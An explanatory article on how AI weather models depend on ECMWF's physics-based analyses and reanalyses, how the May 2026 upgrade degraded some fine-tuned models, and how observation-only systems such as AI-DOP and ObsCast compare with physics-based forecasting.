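A weather service that stopped all physics-based forecasting would soon have trouble running its AI models too. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan write in *ECMWF Newsletter #183* that the vast majority of AI weather models depend on ECMWF's data. The next generation of training data will come from the same kind of source. ECMWF has begun producing ERA6, the successor to ERA5, and expects the first part, covering 2007 onwards, towards the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, ECMWF, 2026).

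ECMWF's upgrade of May 2026 showed how closely AI models depend on the analysis they start from. The upgrade made the analysis more accurate, and the physics-based forecasts improved. But in a two-month trial beforehand, GraphCast, Aurora and the old version of AIFS all became less accurate when they started from the new analysis, while Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet hardly changed. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues attribute the difference to fine-tuning. They say that extra training on ECMWF's earlier analyses had made the first three models more accurate but also more sensitive to the exact characteristics of their starting data. GraphCast's six-day forecasts became too cold over north-eastern Europe and Russia, possibly because the upgrade changed how ECMWF represents sea ice.

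ECMWF restored AIFS's accuracy by fine-tuning it again with data from the new system. A small weather service may not have the staff or data to do that. Its AI model could suddenly become less accurate when a centre abroad changes its system, and without regular checks the service might not find out until a warning failed.

Forecasting directly from observations would remove this dependence. ECMWF has built a real-time prototype of AI-DOP, a version of AIFS trained only on observations. According to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (3 November 2026), the model processes the latest 30 hours of observations in six-hour windows, then starts its forecast within minutes of the last data arriving. ECMWF runs two versions every day, with grids of about 100 km and 30 km. The prototype so far uses only some of the available observations, and it has to handle gaps, delays and faulty readings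 that researchers can clean up in past data.

The approach already competes with physics-based models over short periods and limited areas. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) presents ObsCast, a Microsoft system that forecasts up to 18 hours ahead on a grid of about 5 km. One network learns to build a complete map of current conditions from weather station, satellite and radar data, and a second learns to predict how such maps develop. Over the United States, ObsCast mostly had smaller errors than NOAA's 3 km physics-based model when the team checked both against weather stations. It fell slightly behind on temperature after 14 hours, and its errors grew along the Canadian border, because it doesn't receive a continuous forecast of the weather arriving from outside its area. It also predicted heavy rain less accurately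 than light rain.

Eighteen hours is too short for many warnings, and Zhao and colleagues write that earlier systems trained only on observations still perform significantly worse than operational physics-based models. Dropping physics-based data would also not solve the problem with record-breaking events, because the observations of past decades contain no more unprecedented heatwaves than ERA5 does. A network trained on them would still have to forecast such heat without examples.
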